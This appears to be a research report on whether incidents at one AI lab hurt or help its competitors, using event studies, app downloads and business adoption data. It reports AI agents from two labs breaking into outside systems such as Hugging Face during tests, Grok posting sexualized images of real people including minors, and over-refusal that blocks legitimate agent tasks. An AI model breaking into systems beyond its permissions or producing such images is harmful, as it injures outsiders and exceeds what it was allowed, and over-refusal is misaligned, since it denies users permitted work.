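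- They used a *triple difference*, which follows the gap between sales of Teslas and of other electric and hybrid cars. If Democrats were simply growing keener on all such cars, both sides of the gap would grow and the effect would cancel out. This gave a loss of 1.26 million for Tesla and a gain of 22% for its rivals.

The triple difference assumes that each lost Tesla sale became a sale for a rival, so only the straight-line method estimates rivals' gains separately. By that estimate, rivals gained 0.98 of a sale for each one Tesla lost, which is almost complete substitution.

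Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) reports that industry analysts were sceptical of the size of these estimates. They imply that without the backlash Tesla would have sold roughly a million cars a year in the United States, when its best year was about 671,000. Kenneth Gillingham, one of the researchers, replied that Tesla could have made that many. Even if the true loss was half as large, rivals would probably still have gained, because Musk's politics gave nobody a reason to distrust another company's electric car.

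A safety failure can help a rival. In February 2007, contamination forced a recall of Peter Pan peanut butter, which had about 10% of the American market. Bakhtavoryan and colleagues used household purchase records from 2006 to 2008 and the number of confirmed illnesses to estimate how demand for each brand responded. They found that demand rose for Jif, the market leader with 35%, and that buyers reacted within three weeks.

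In an earlier analysis of the same recall, Bakhtavoryan, Capps and Salin (2011) also found a gain for Jif, but a loss for Skippy, the other big national brand. For peanut butter as a whole, they found a rise in demand in 2011 but a temporary fall in a later analysis. This evidence is weaker than the Tesla study because they had no unaffected market for comparison. Still, Jif's gain shows that a nearly identical product can escape most of the blame, perhaps because buyers attributed the contamination to one company's factory.

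An AI incident may look like one company's fault or like a problem other labs share. Customers could blame OpenAI's deal with the Department of War on its leaders, much as drivers blamed Musk. A model behaving dangerously seems more like the lead paint case, because other labs build their models in similar ways. A leak caused by one company's careless handling of passwords would be closer to the peanut butter case. But the Volkswagen scandal shows that even a fault obviously specific to one company can hurt innocent ones.

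### When buyers can leave the category

A scandal can reduce innocent companies' sales only if customers have an alternative to what the industry sells. Parents who were worried about lead in toys could buy their children other presents, but most people who need to cross a continent have no good alternative to flying. This may partly explain why crashes have had so little effect on airline traffic. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared demand after accidents with the demand they would have expected without an accident. They found little or no effect before the US government deregulated airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards.

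If so few passengers left an airline after a crash, its rivals had few to gain. The slightly stronger response after deregulation may be because passengers had more airlines to choose from, but the evidence is too weak to support a firm conclusion. Passengers may also stay because they see a crash as bad luck, with almost no bearing on their next flight. AI customers might take the same view of a rare accident.

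Customers can also leave one part of a market for another. In 2016 it emerged that employees of Wells Fargo, a large American bank, had opened accounts without customers' permission. Yang (2021), in *Trust as an Entry Barrier*, used difference-in-differences to show that borrowers in areas more exposed to the scandal became more likely to get their mortgages from financial technology companies. A rival that offers the same product can apparently gain from a scandal by being a different kind of company from the one at fault.

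No one knows how many AI customers could do without AI. In October 2026, 43% of the businesses in Ramp's sample still paid for no AI, so many firms can evidently manage without it. A software company that has reorganised its work around coding agents would find it much harder to stop using AI, and is more likely to switch to another supplier or perhaps to an open-weight model, which it can run on its own computers. Contagion would therefore probably affect mainly casual users and firms that have not yet adopted AI, while substitution would come mainly from customers who depend on it.

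### When rivals have room for more customers

A rival can gain sales from a scandal only if it can supply the extra customers. Toymakers usually start planning Christmas products about a year and a half ahead, and shops order about a year ahead, so an innocent toymaker had almost no chance to bring out, say, a range made outside China in time for Christmas 2007. Tesla's rivals, by contrast, had two and a half years to increase production.

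Peter Pan was missing from the shelves for 27 weeks, so its customers had to buy something else or go without. If they had all switched to other brands in proportion to those brands' market shares, Jif's share would have risen from 35% to 38.9%. By the break-even formula for a market with two companies, contagion would then have had to drive away 10% of peanut butter buyers before Jif lost sales overall.

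AI labs need enough computer chips to run their models for new customers, but they don't need factories or shelf space. Outsiders mostly don't know how much spare capacity each lab has, and it can change quickly when a new model becomes popular. A lab that is short of chips might have to limit use or raise prices just as its rival's customers arrive. New users of a free chatbot would use capacity without paying, so a lab might prefer to save its chips for businesses. Most of OpenAI's customers in Ramp's sample already pay Anthropic too, so many of them could move work there on the day of an incident at OpenAI if Anthropic had enough chips.

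## How investors divide the damage between a company and its rivals

Sales figures can take months to show who gained from a scandal, but share prices react within minutes because investors sell a company's shares as soon as they expect it to lose customers. A rival's shares should rise if investors expect more substitution than contagion, and fall if they expect the reverse. An *event study* estimates how much of a share price's movement around the time of the news was caused by the news.

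A share price reflects all the profit that investors expect, so a rival's shares can fall after an incident even if it loses no customers. Investors may expect lawsuits or new regulation to reduce its profit.

### How an event study works

The researcher first takes an estimation period, usually several months of trading before the event, and measures how the share normally moves with the market. The simplest version fits a straight line:

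normal return = *α* + *β* × market return

Here *α* is the share's average daily return when the market does not move, and *β* is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. The *abnormal return* on each day around the event is what remains after subtracting the normal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

The *cumulative abnormal return*, or CAR, is the sum of the abnormal returns over the days around the event. Researchers often use three days, from the day before the news to the day after, because news can leak early or arrive after trading closes.

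Suppose we want to know how an incident at company A affected rival B. In the estimation period, B's *α* was 0 and its *β* was 1.2. The numbers here are invented.

| Day | Market return | B's normal return | B's actual return | B's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Day of the news | −2.0% | −2.4% | −4.4% | −2.0% |
| Day after | −0.5% | −0.6% | −1.4% | −0.8% |
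| Total | −2.0% | −2.4% | −5.4% | −3.0% |

B's shares fell by 5.4%, but the market's fall explains 2.4 points of that, which leaves a CAR of −3.0%.

The last step is to test whether chance could explain the CAR. If B's abnormal returns typically varied by 1.5% a day in the estimation period, their sum over three days would typically vary by about 1.5% × √3, or 2.6%. Dividing the CAR by this figure gives a *t-statistic* of −1.15. Researchers usually look for a value beyond about ±1.96, which chance alone would produce only 5% of the time. B's CAR would have to reach about ±5.1% to meet that threshold, so a study of one incident and one rival can detect only large effects. Averaging over 25 unrelated incidents cuts the noise to a fifth, so an average CAR of −3% would be very strong evidence of a real effect.

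Like the difference-in-differences for German cars, a CAR cannot separate contagion from substitution. B's −3% could be a 4% loss from contagion and a 1% gain from substitution, or a 13% loss and a 10% gain. A CAR of zero could come from two large effects that cancel out.

### What bankruptcies do to competitors

The classic study of rivals' share prices, Lang and Stulz's *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (1992), is about bankruptcies. It found that when a company announced bankruptcy, the total value of its competitors fell by 1% on average. The fall was larger in industries that had a lot of debt or where the bankrupt company's shares had normally moved closely with its competitors'. But in highly concentrated industries with little debt, competitors gained. *Competitive Dynamics*, a guide from the event-study software website EventStudyTools,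 puts this gain at about 2.2%.

In a concentrated industry, each competitor can gain more of a company's customers. If a company closes and its customers spread evenly over the others, the others grow by about 2% if it had 2% of the market and by a third if it had 25%. Companies with few competitors can also charge customers more than it costs to serve them, so each new customer is worth more.

Debt magnifies the effect of a change in a company's value on its shares. If a company is worth $100 million and owes $60 million, its shares are worth $40 million, so a $2 million loss lowers their value by 5%, compared with 2% if it had no debt. Debt would magnify a gain too, but a company with large debts may not be able to borrow what it needs to expand and serve customers who leave a rival.

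Other studies mostly support this pattern. Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, found that when a company went bankrupt, its surviving rivals' shares rose in the airline industry but fell in the railroad industry. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* found that companies pay more to borrow in the two years surrounding a rival's bankruptcy, but that the increase is smaller in concentrated industries. A rival's incident could similarly make funding more expensive for labs that depend on outside money, even if they lose no customers.

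Large competitors seem to lose more than small ones. According to EventStudyTools, Ferris, Jayaraman and Makhija (1997) found that competitors lost an average of 0.56% over the three days around a bankruptcy filing when weighted by company size, but only 0.12% when weighted equally. Together, the competitors lost about $3.32 for every $1 that the bankrupt company's shareholders lost. The ratio is high partly because the shares of a company about to go bankrupt are usually worth very little already.

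### Which way AI would go

If Lang and Stulz's results apply to AI labs, the labs should be more likely to gain from each other's troubles when their market is more concentrated. How concentrated it is depends on how the market is defined. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) cites 2024 figures showing that three suppliers provided 44% of the third-party AI models used by British financial firms, up from 18% in 2022.

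The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. Three suppliers with about 14.7% each would add only 645 points, and under American merger guidelines a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. But the British figures cover AI models of every kind. If three labs held hypothetical shares of 40%, 35% and 25% of the market for the most capable models, the index for that market would be 3,450.

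Investors also seem to treat AI companies as a group, which points towards contagion. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranked companies by how sensitive their shares were to AI developments. In the days after a leading lab released a major model, the most sensitive shares gained 1.7% more than the least sensitive, or 0.9% more after adjustment for other known influences on returns. The adjusted figure was significant only at the 10% level. Bad news about one lab's model might well move many AI-related shares too, by lowering them.

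A bankruptcy is also a poor model of an AI incident in that it often takes a competitor out of the market, whereas a lab that has an incident usually keeps selling. Rivals therefore have fewer customers to gain from an incident than from a bankruptcy.

Data breaches and product recalls are closer to AI incidents, and on average they have hurt rivals. When hackers stole customer data from the American retailer Target in 2013, the shares of about 168 other retailers fell abnormally, according to a study cited by EventStudyTools. Large retailers and those that resembled Target lost more. EventStudyTools also describes research on recalls, in which competitors lost on average but did better when the hazard was severe or the company at fault handled the recall passively. A lab that responds badly to an incident might therefore lose more customers to its rivals. However, EventStudyTools warns against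 applying old estimates to modern markets, and Lang and Stulz's data end in 1989.

### Two studies of AI failures

Researchers have done event studies of AI failures too, but the two main ones say little about labs that compete with each other.

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at publicly traded companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, especially for small companies and in more recent years. Failures of accuracy did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This ranking suggests that investors worried more about AI that didn't work than about AI that was dangerous. But the researchers treat the failures as a cost of adopting AI, and they measured the effect on the company whose service failed, not on competing suppliers of AI.

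*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) studied five American banks and financial firms that had AI incidents, as well as the wider financial industry. The five firms had an average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −21.04%, while the industry lost 0.13% over three days.

An average over five firms can depend almost entirely on one of them. If four firms had each lost 5%, an 85% loss at the fifth would produce the 21% average. The 0.13% is also small compared with how much an industry's shares normally move. If financial shares as a group typically moved by 0.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, the three-day average over five incidents would vary by about 0.4% by chance.

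If the 0.13% is real, though, it could be a lot of money. A hypothetical $10 billion firm that loses 21% of its value loses $2.1 billion, while 0.13% of a hypothetical $5 trillion industry is $6.5 billion. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had lower cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than firms without them, but firms already in trouble may be more likely to have incidents.

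This industry is finance, so even a reliable figure would measure contagion between companies that use AI rather than between the labs that build it. When a bank's AI fails, investors may mark down other banks, the lab that supplied the model, or that lab's rivals. Only the losses at rival labs would be contagion between labs.

Better data for such a study now exist. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents recorded in public databases between January 2016 and September 2026, and labelled which company provided each AI system and which deployed it. A researcher could pick out the incidents in which a lab's own model was at fault and check how its rivals' share prices moved.

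The dates would need more work before they could be used in an event study, which requires the day investors found out about each incident. Of the 1,901 incidents that the paper matched to companies, 1,036 are dated by when they began and 865 by when a database recorded them. Investors may have found out on a different day.

### When share prices move together

An event study can make an effect look more certain than it is. The usual test assumes that each abnormal return is independent evidence and that shares are no more volatile around an incident than at other times. Both can be wrong, and correcting for them changed the result of a large study of cyber incidents.

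In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues used 106,248 news headlines to identify 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The companies lost an average of 0.74% to 0.89% of their value over three days, depending on the method. Earlier studies had found similar losses.

The table shows the t-statistics for 126 of these incidents. The "no market" row compares each share's return with its own average, without adjusting for the market. The "three-factor" row adjusts for the market and for the different returns of small companies and of companies whose shares are cheap relative to their assets.

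| Method | Average CAR | Uncorrected | Corrected for correlation | Corrected for correlation and volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No market | −0.88% | −2.26 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| Three-factor | −0.84% | −2.58 | −2.10 | −1.23 |

Both averages are significant at the 5% level before any correction. The average in the "no market" row, which still includes the market's own movements, is no longer significant after correcting for correlation. The three-factor average loses significance only after a further correction for volatility.

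*Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the correction for correlation, which divides the t-statistic by √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Here *n* is the number of companies and *r* is the average correlation between the parts of their returns that the model does not explain. With 48 companies and an *r* of 0.012, the divisor is 1.25, so even this small correlation reduces the t-statistic by a fifth.

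The problem would be much worse for rivals of an AI lab, because a single incident affects them all on the same day and their shares probably move together anyway. With ten rivals and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1.92, and the rivals provide about as much evidence as 2.7 unrelated companies. Since adding more rivals hardly helps, stronger evidence has to come from more incidents.

The correction for volatility addresses the separate problem that share prices can vary more than usual around incidents. If some companies' shares rise by 10% around their incidents and others fall by 12%, an average loss of 0.8% could easily be chance, even if it would be unusual in a calm month.

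Maréchal and colleagues therefore cast doubt on the evidence that cyber incidents reduce companies' value, but they did not show that the loss is zero. The corrections lower our confidence in the estimated loss but barely change its size. The correction for correlation may also be too strict, because it matters most for events on the same day, and most of these incidents happened on different days.

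Some kinds of incident seem to matter more than others. Data breaches cost companies about 1.3% on average, or $1.9 billion, but the median loss was only $105 million, so a few very large companies account for much of the average. The study found no clear loss from ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. The effects of AI incidents may vary just as much by kind, in which case an average over all of them could hide a large effect from the worst kind.

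### When the benchmark contains the spillover

Event studies often control for an industry index as well as a market index, to remove the effect of news about the whole industry. This skews the results if the incident itself moves the industry index. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) explains the problem for lawyers who use event studies to calculate investors' losses.

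Two examples come from before the AI boom. In July 2020 the chipmaker Intel announced long delays to its next generation of chips. Its shares fell sharply, while those of its competitor AMD rose. AMD's gain would raise an industry index that includes it, so the method would predict too high a return for Intel and overstate its loss. In June 2021 American regulators approved Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen's shares rose, and so did those of Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug. An index that includes Eli Lilly would reflect part of the good news, so the method would understate Biogen's gain.

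The error is worse for a study of rivals. Suppose A's incident lowers A's shares by 5% and raises B's by 3%. If B makes up half the industry index (which excludes A) and nothing else moves, the index rises by 1.5%. If both shares normally move one for one with the index, the method estimates A's loss at 6.5% and B's gain at only 1.5%. If B's shares fall by 3% instead, the method estimates a loss of 3.5% for A and 1.5% for B.

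The method halves the measured effect on B in both cases. If the index consisted entirely of rivals that reacted as B did, the measured effect would be zero. An industry benchmark can therefore completely hide an incident's large effect on rivals.

Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving the affected companies out of the index, using only the whole market as the benchmark, or looking at price movements within the day. Each option has a drawback. With only a market benchmark, for example, the effect of a chip shortage announced on the same day would look like an effect of the incident.

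It is also hard to find companies that AI news does not affect. In February 2026 Anthropic launched a tool for legal work, and shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal information and software, fell. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studied trading around other news about Anthropic later that month. It compared seven control companies with eight companies that sell older software services and 16 financial firms that rely on such systems. Trading volume was about twice normal for both the software sellers and the controls, so the controls may have been reacting to the same news. The study concerned what AI can do, not a safety incident, and it did not cover rival labs.

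### Which labs have a share price

Until recently, neither of the two leading labs had publicly traded shares. Anthropic's began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after it raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) called it the biggest public offering ever. OpenAI is still private. In August 2026 its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). By December it planned to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

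Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been publicly traded for years, and SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, went public in June 2026. But their share prices also reflect other businesses, such as advertising and rocket launches. If selling AI models made up a tenth of Alphabet's value, a 5% gain in that business would raise Alphabet's shares by only 0.5%, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. So when labs' agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, no share price could directly show how investors thought the incidents had affected OpenAI or Anthropic.

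Private fundraising also gives a valuation, but slowly and crudely. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion in September to $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it had expected. Comparing two figures months apart cannot separate the effect of one incident from that of everything else that happened in between.

Anthropic is mainly an AI company, so its shares should be more informative once they have a longer trading history. By 4 December they had traded on only 11 days, and researchers usually want at least a hundred to estimate how a share normally moves. The first few days are also a poor guide to normal behaviour. The shares sold for $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

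Anthropic's shares could also make stock-index benchmarks less reliable. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, reports that index funds are likely to hold the shares over time. A company worth over a trillion dollars can noticeably move a technology index, so a researcher studying how Anthropic's share price reacts to a rival's incident would have to leave Anthropic out of the benchmark.

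By about May 2027, Anthropic's stock should have enough trading history for a basic event study of how an incident at OpenAI affects Anthropic's value. Researchers can't do the same for the effect of an Anthropic incident on OpenAI until OpenAI has listed and traded for several months.

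## How far AI customers move after a controversy or an incident

The best-documented movement of AI customers happened over the weekend of 28 February 2026. That Friday, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, because the company would not let the Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. Calls to cancel ChatGPT spread on social media, and one on Reddit got 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

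The table gives Sensor Tower's estimates of how much US downloads and uninstalls changed from the day before. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* reports the ChatGPT figures.

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |

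In the month before, ChatGPT's uninstalls had typically changed by about 9% from one day to the next, so Saturday's jump was clearly a reaction to the news. Downloads fell much less than the headlines suggested. They rose on Friday before falling twice, so Sunday's downloads were only about 6% below Thursday's.

Claude's downloads roughly doubled in two days. They then passed ChatGPT's in the United States for the first time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Claude had already been climbing, though, from outside the top 100 apps in late January.

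### From downloads to market share

Without base levels, we can't tell from these percentages how much market share moved. Apptopia, another firm that estimates app use, put ChatGPT's share of daily US chatbot app users at 45.3% in January 2026. Suppose again that one ChatGPT user in a thousand deletes the app on an ordinary day. On a day with four times as many uninstalls as usual, ChatGPT would lose an extra 0.3% of its users, or about 0.14 points of market share.

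ChatGPT was losing share much faster than that before the dispute. Its share had been 69.1% a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*), so it had been losing about two points a month. At the hypothetical uninstall rate, the surge would have had to last about two weeks to match the loss in one ordinary month.

ChatGPT may have kept growing despite that decline. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that the market for these apps grew by 152% over the same year. If this refers to daily users, as the shares do, ChatGPT's daily users rose by about 65% while its share fell by a third.

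Claude's lead over ChatGPT in downloads is better evidence than the percentage jumps, because it compares how many downloads each app had. But downloads count new users, and most people who wanted ChatGPT already had it. In January, all the apps outside the top three, including Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek, together had 14.3% of daily users.

There seem to be no public figures on how many of the people who switched to Claude that weekend stayed with it. A retention rate would show this, such as the share of people who installed Claude on 28 February and still opened it a month later. Claude was still the top app in the United States on 6 March, but chart positions don't measure retention, and it could have held that place even if everyone who installed it on the first day had stopped using it.

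The weekend is also poor evidence about accidents, because the dispute was over values. On paper, the two companies differed less than it seemed. Axios reports that the department's deal with OpenAI included limits similar to Anthropic's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI soon added an explicit ban on intentional surveillance of people in the United States.

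Anthropic's defence had no visible effect on how many businesses paid for AI, though it might have put some off. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, a criticism that applied to every lab's models. The share of businesses in Ramp's sample that paid for AI still rose by 2.8 percentage points in March, more than in either of the two previous months.

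### Grok's growth during the image scandal

In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused serious harm in public. Users asked it for altered, nearly nude images of real people, including minors, and it posted large numbers of them on the social network X. Governments opened investigations.

Grok gained users that month. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that its daily downloads rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, just as the news broke. Its share of daily American chatbot app users rose from 12.0% in December to 15.2% in January. *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (Reuters, 2026) reports a rise from 14% to 17.8%. Reuters' figures are higher apparently because they cover only the three largest apps, whose shares add up to 100%.

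Grok's share had grown by a little under one point a month during 2025, so a gain of 3.2 points was well above its trend. Publicity from the scandal may have attracted users, but X was also promoting Grok heavily by putting it in its navigation bar and including better versions in some paid subscriptions. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Reuters that this promotion was probably the main reason for the growth.

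Grok's user base kept growing, even though ChatGPT and Gemini were free and easy to switch to. We can't tell how many people left Grok in disgust, because new users may have outnumbered them.

One likely reason is that the people harmed were mostly not the customers. Lead paint threatened the buyers' children, and contaminated peanut butter sickened the people who ate it. Grok's images harmed the people pictured in them, while some of its users got what they had asked for. X stopped Grok's account on the network from making such images, but Reuters found that users could still get them from the separate chatbot in February.

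### Business customers, month by month

Businesses may react differently from people with a free app, and Ramp's adoption rates track businesses through the year. The table combines Ramp's monthly reports, from *Anthropic's breakout month* for January to Kharazian's for October. The June and July figures for Google come from IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026), a Chinese news report on Ramp's data. Dashes mark missing figures.

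| Month (2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI | Any AI | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 35.9% | 19.5% | 4.5% | – | 46.8% | Grok image scandal |
| February | 34.4% | 24.4% | 4.7% | under 2% | 47.6% | Department of War dispute (from 27 February) |
| March | 35.2% | 30.6% | – | – | 50.4% | |
| April, old method | 32.3% | 34.4% | – | – | 50.6% | |
| April, new method | 39.6% | 38.5% | – | – | – | |
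| May | 39.5% | 41.0% | – | – | – | |
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | 6.4% | 3.1% | – | US order suspends Fable 5 |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% | – | OpenAI, then Anthropic, disclose break-ins by their agents |
| August | 39.8%, later 39.5% | 43.8%, later 43.5% | – | 3.5% | 55.2% | |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% | – | 4.1% | 55.9% | |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | – | 6.3% | 56.8% | |

April has two rows because Ramp changed its method in June to capture more of large companies' spending. I calculated the second row by working back from the changes Ramp reported for May.

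The change raised OpenAI's April rate by 7.3 points and Anthropic's by 4.1, probably more than any incident has moved either rate. Rates from before and after the change are therefore not comparable. Google's rates are probably too low throughout, because many firms get Gemini with Google's Workspace office software.

Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that OpenAI fell 1.5 points among businesses in February, the largest monthly fall Ramp had recorded for any AI company, while Anthropic gained a record 4.9 points. At first sight, this looks like businesses punishing OpenAI. Ramp suggests that Anthropic had become "cool", and mentions that the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz started using Claude after the backlash against OpenAI.

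But February ended the day after OpenAI announced its deal, so almost all of that month's change came before the dispute. OpenAI's fall may also have been smaller than the table shows. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* gives OpenAI's February lead as 11 points, not 10, which suggests that later data raised OpenAI's February rate to about 35.4%.

In March, the first full month after the dispute, Anthropic set another record by gaining 6.3 points, while OpenAI lost about 0.2 on the revised figure. Okta, which sells login software to companies, also found that Anthropic overtook OpenAI that month on one of its measures. The dispute's effect is unclear because Anthropic's monthly gains were already growing, from 1.6 points in December to 2.8 in January and 4.9 in February. The dispute added 1.4 points in March if Anthropic would otherwise have repeated its February gain, but it may have added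 nothing if the gains would have kept growing anyway.

Most of the businesses that started paying for Anthropic in March do not seem to have left OpenAI. The share of businesses that paid for AI but not for Anthropic fell by 3.4 percentage points, while the share paying for OpenAI hardly changed, so many OpenAI customers probably added Anthropic as a second supplier.

Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, which may have limited how much it gained from OpenAI's trouble. Every plan had usage limits, and Ramp described the company as turning away revenue. Its customers had frequent outages in April, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

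### No visible dip after the break-ins

OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so August was the first full month in which businesses could react. OpenAI's adoption rate had fallen by 0.1 points in both May and June. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that it rose by 0.23 points in July, and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports a rise of 0.09 points in August. The rate then rose by 1.1 points in September and stayed level in October.

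These figures don't rule out a small loss. Ramp later lowered its August rates for both companies by about 0.3 points. Rates also move for other reasons. OpenAI's fell by 0.9 points in September 2025 during a broad decline in AI buying, according to Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?*.

*Churn*, the share of customers who cancel in a given month, was around 4% at both OpenAI and Anthropic in January. If the break-in had raised OpenAI's churn to 5% for a month, its adoption rate would have been 0.4 points lower, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary revision. If churn had doubled to 8%, the rate would have been 1.6 points lower, and that drop should have been visible unless new customers replaced the ones who left. A mass departure is therefore unlikely, but an extra 1% of OpenAI's business customers could have left unnoticed. Firms on annual contracts may also decide to leave long before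 they stop paying.

Ramp now puts the median monthly AI spend among the top 1% of firms at $8,568 per employee in August, above the July figure. It had first reported a 9.7% fall that month, from $7,976 to $7,205, and its economist, Ara Kharazian, suggested summer holidays and price cuts as reasons. The reported fall seems to have come from incomplete data, so there was probably no drop in spending to attribute to the break-ins.

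OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% between the second quarter and the third, to $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). It might have risen more without the break-ins, but the company did not lose much business overall.

Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, based on another company's card payments, did find that Anthropic retook the lead in spending from OpenAI that month. However, customers had only the last ten days of July to react to OpenAI's disclosure, and Anthropic had been able to sell Fable 5 again since July 1.

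There is also no clear sign that the break-ins slowed AI adoption overall. Ramp described growth in adoption as slowing in August, and adoption rose 0.6 points in September, against the usual one point or so. But it had risen only 0.2 points in April, months before the break-ins, and growth returned to one point in October.

### Why so few businesses left

*Switching costs*, which are what a customer has to spend or give up to change supplier, seem to be low for AI models. In May, Ramp called the cost of moving between Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools minimal. A monthly churn of 4% also suggests that switching costs are low. At that rate, if every customer were equally likely to cancel, a company would lose almost two fifths of its customers in a year.

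A firm that has built its own agents on one lab's tools is harder to move because it would have to rebuild and test them elsewhere. Ramp (2026) argues that the suppliers with real lock-in are diversified companies such as Google and Microsoft, whose customers also depend on their other software.

The missing dip is more surprising because customers can switch AI providers easily. But they can also easily use several at once, so a business alarmed by the break-in could have given OpenAI less work without cancelling. In January about 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Firms trying open-weight models mostly kept their existing suppliers too. Of the businesses that used platforms offering such models in June, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*.

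An incident may therefore influence new customers more than existing ones, because new customers have no supplier to switch from. In February, Anthropic won about 70% of the first-time buyers who chose between it and OpenAI, a reversal of the 2025 pattern. Ramp does not appear to have published a comparable figure for the months after the break-ins.

Price and new models could also have hidden a loss of customers over the break-in, because OpenAI had attractive products to sell at the time. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost businesses about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, while Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reported in August that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic. Kharazian linked this to Fable's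 price and data storage rules, and to developers liking OpenAI's new products. Anthropic's adoption rate still rose slightly more than OpenAI's between June and September, by 1.4 points against 1.1.

Customers also had no obviously safer lab to go to. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began disclosing break-ins by its own models. The two companies had looked like opposites in February, but by August a business avoiding labs with runaway agents would have had to avoid both leading labs.

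This can't be the whole explanation, because Grok's users had alternatives that were not part of the scandal, and Grok still grew. Perhaps most customers don't react much when an AI system harms someone else. The break-ins happened during tests, and the victims were outsiders, so a firm that used ChatGPT to write code had little reason to think its own work was in danger. Businesses do seem to react to risks to themselves. For example, they disliked Anthropic's plan to keep Fable users' data for 30 days.

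The rise of xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, also suggests that business buyers care more about other things than a supplier's reputation. Its adoption rate more than doubled to 6.3% between June and October, within a year of the image scandal. Kharazian attributes the growth to its coding tool and a popular agent. Businesses still buy Musk's AI even though his politics seem to have driven many car buyers away from Tesla.

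None of this evidence distinguishes businesses that don't care about safety from businesses that have no safer alternative. A serious incident that clearly involved only one of the two leading labs would be a much better test.

### Customers who leave because of safeguards

A lab can also lose customers by being too careful for them. The clearest example is the Department of War, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million but wanted fewer restrictions than Anthropic would accept. The department had a replacement within hours. Anthropic's refusal also brought it new consumer customers.

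That dispute was about contract terms. A more everyday problem is *over-refusal*, when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. A security engineer who asks for help testing their own company's network might get the same refusal as a criminal.

Over-refusal is especially disruptive for agents, because one refusal can stop a long task. If a safeguard wrongly blocks one step in a thousand, someone who asks a chatbot a single question will hardly ever notice, but an agent that needs 200 steps has an 18% chance of being blocked at least once (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). The agent's user sees these failures but not the break-ins that the safeguard prevents.

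Some consumers want looser limits. Kantrowitz writes that xAI built features for sexual conversation into Grok, and he reported in February that OpenAI was planning an adult mode for ChatGPT. He expects labs to find such features harder to resist once they have to report their growth to shareholders every quarter.

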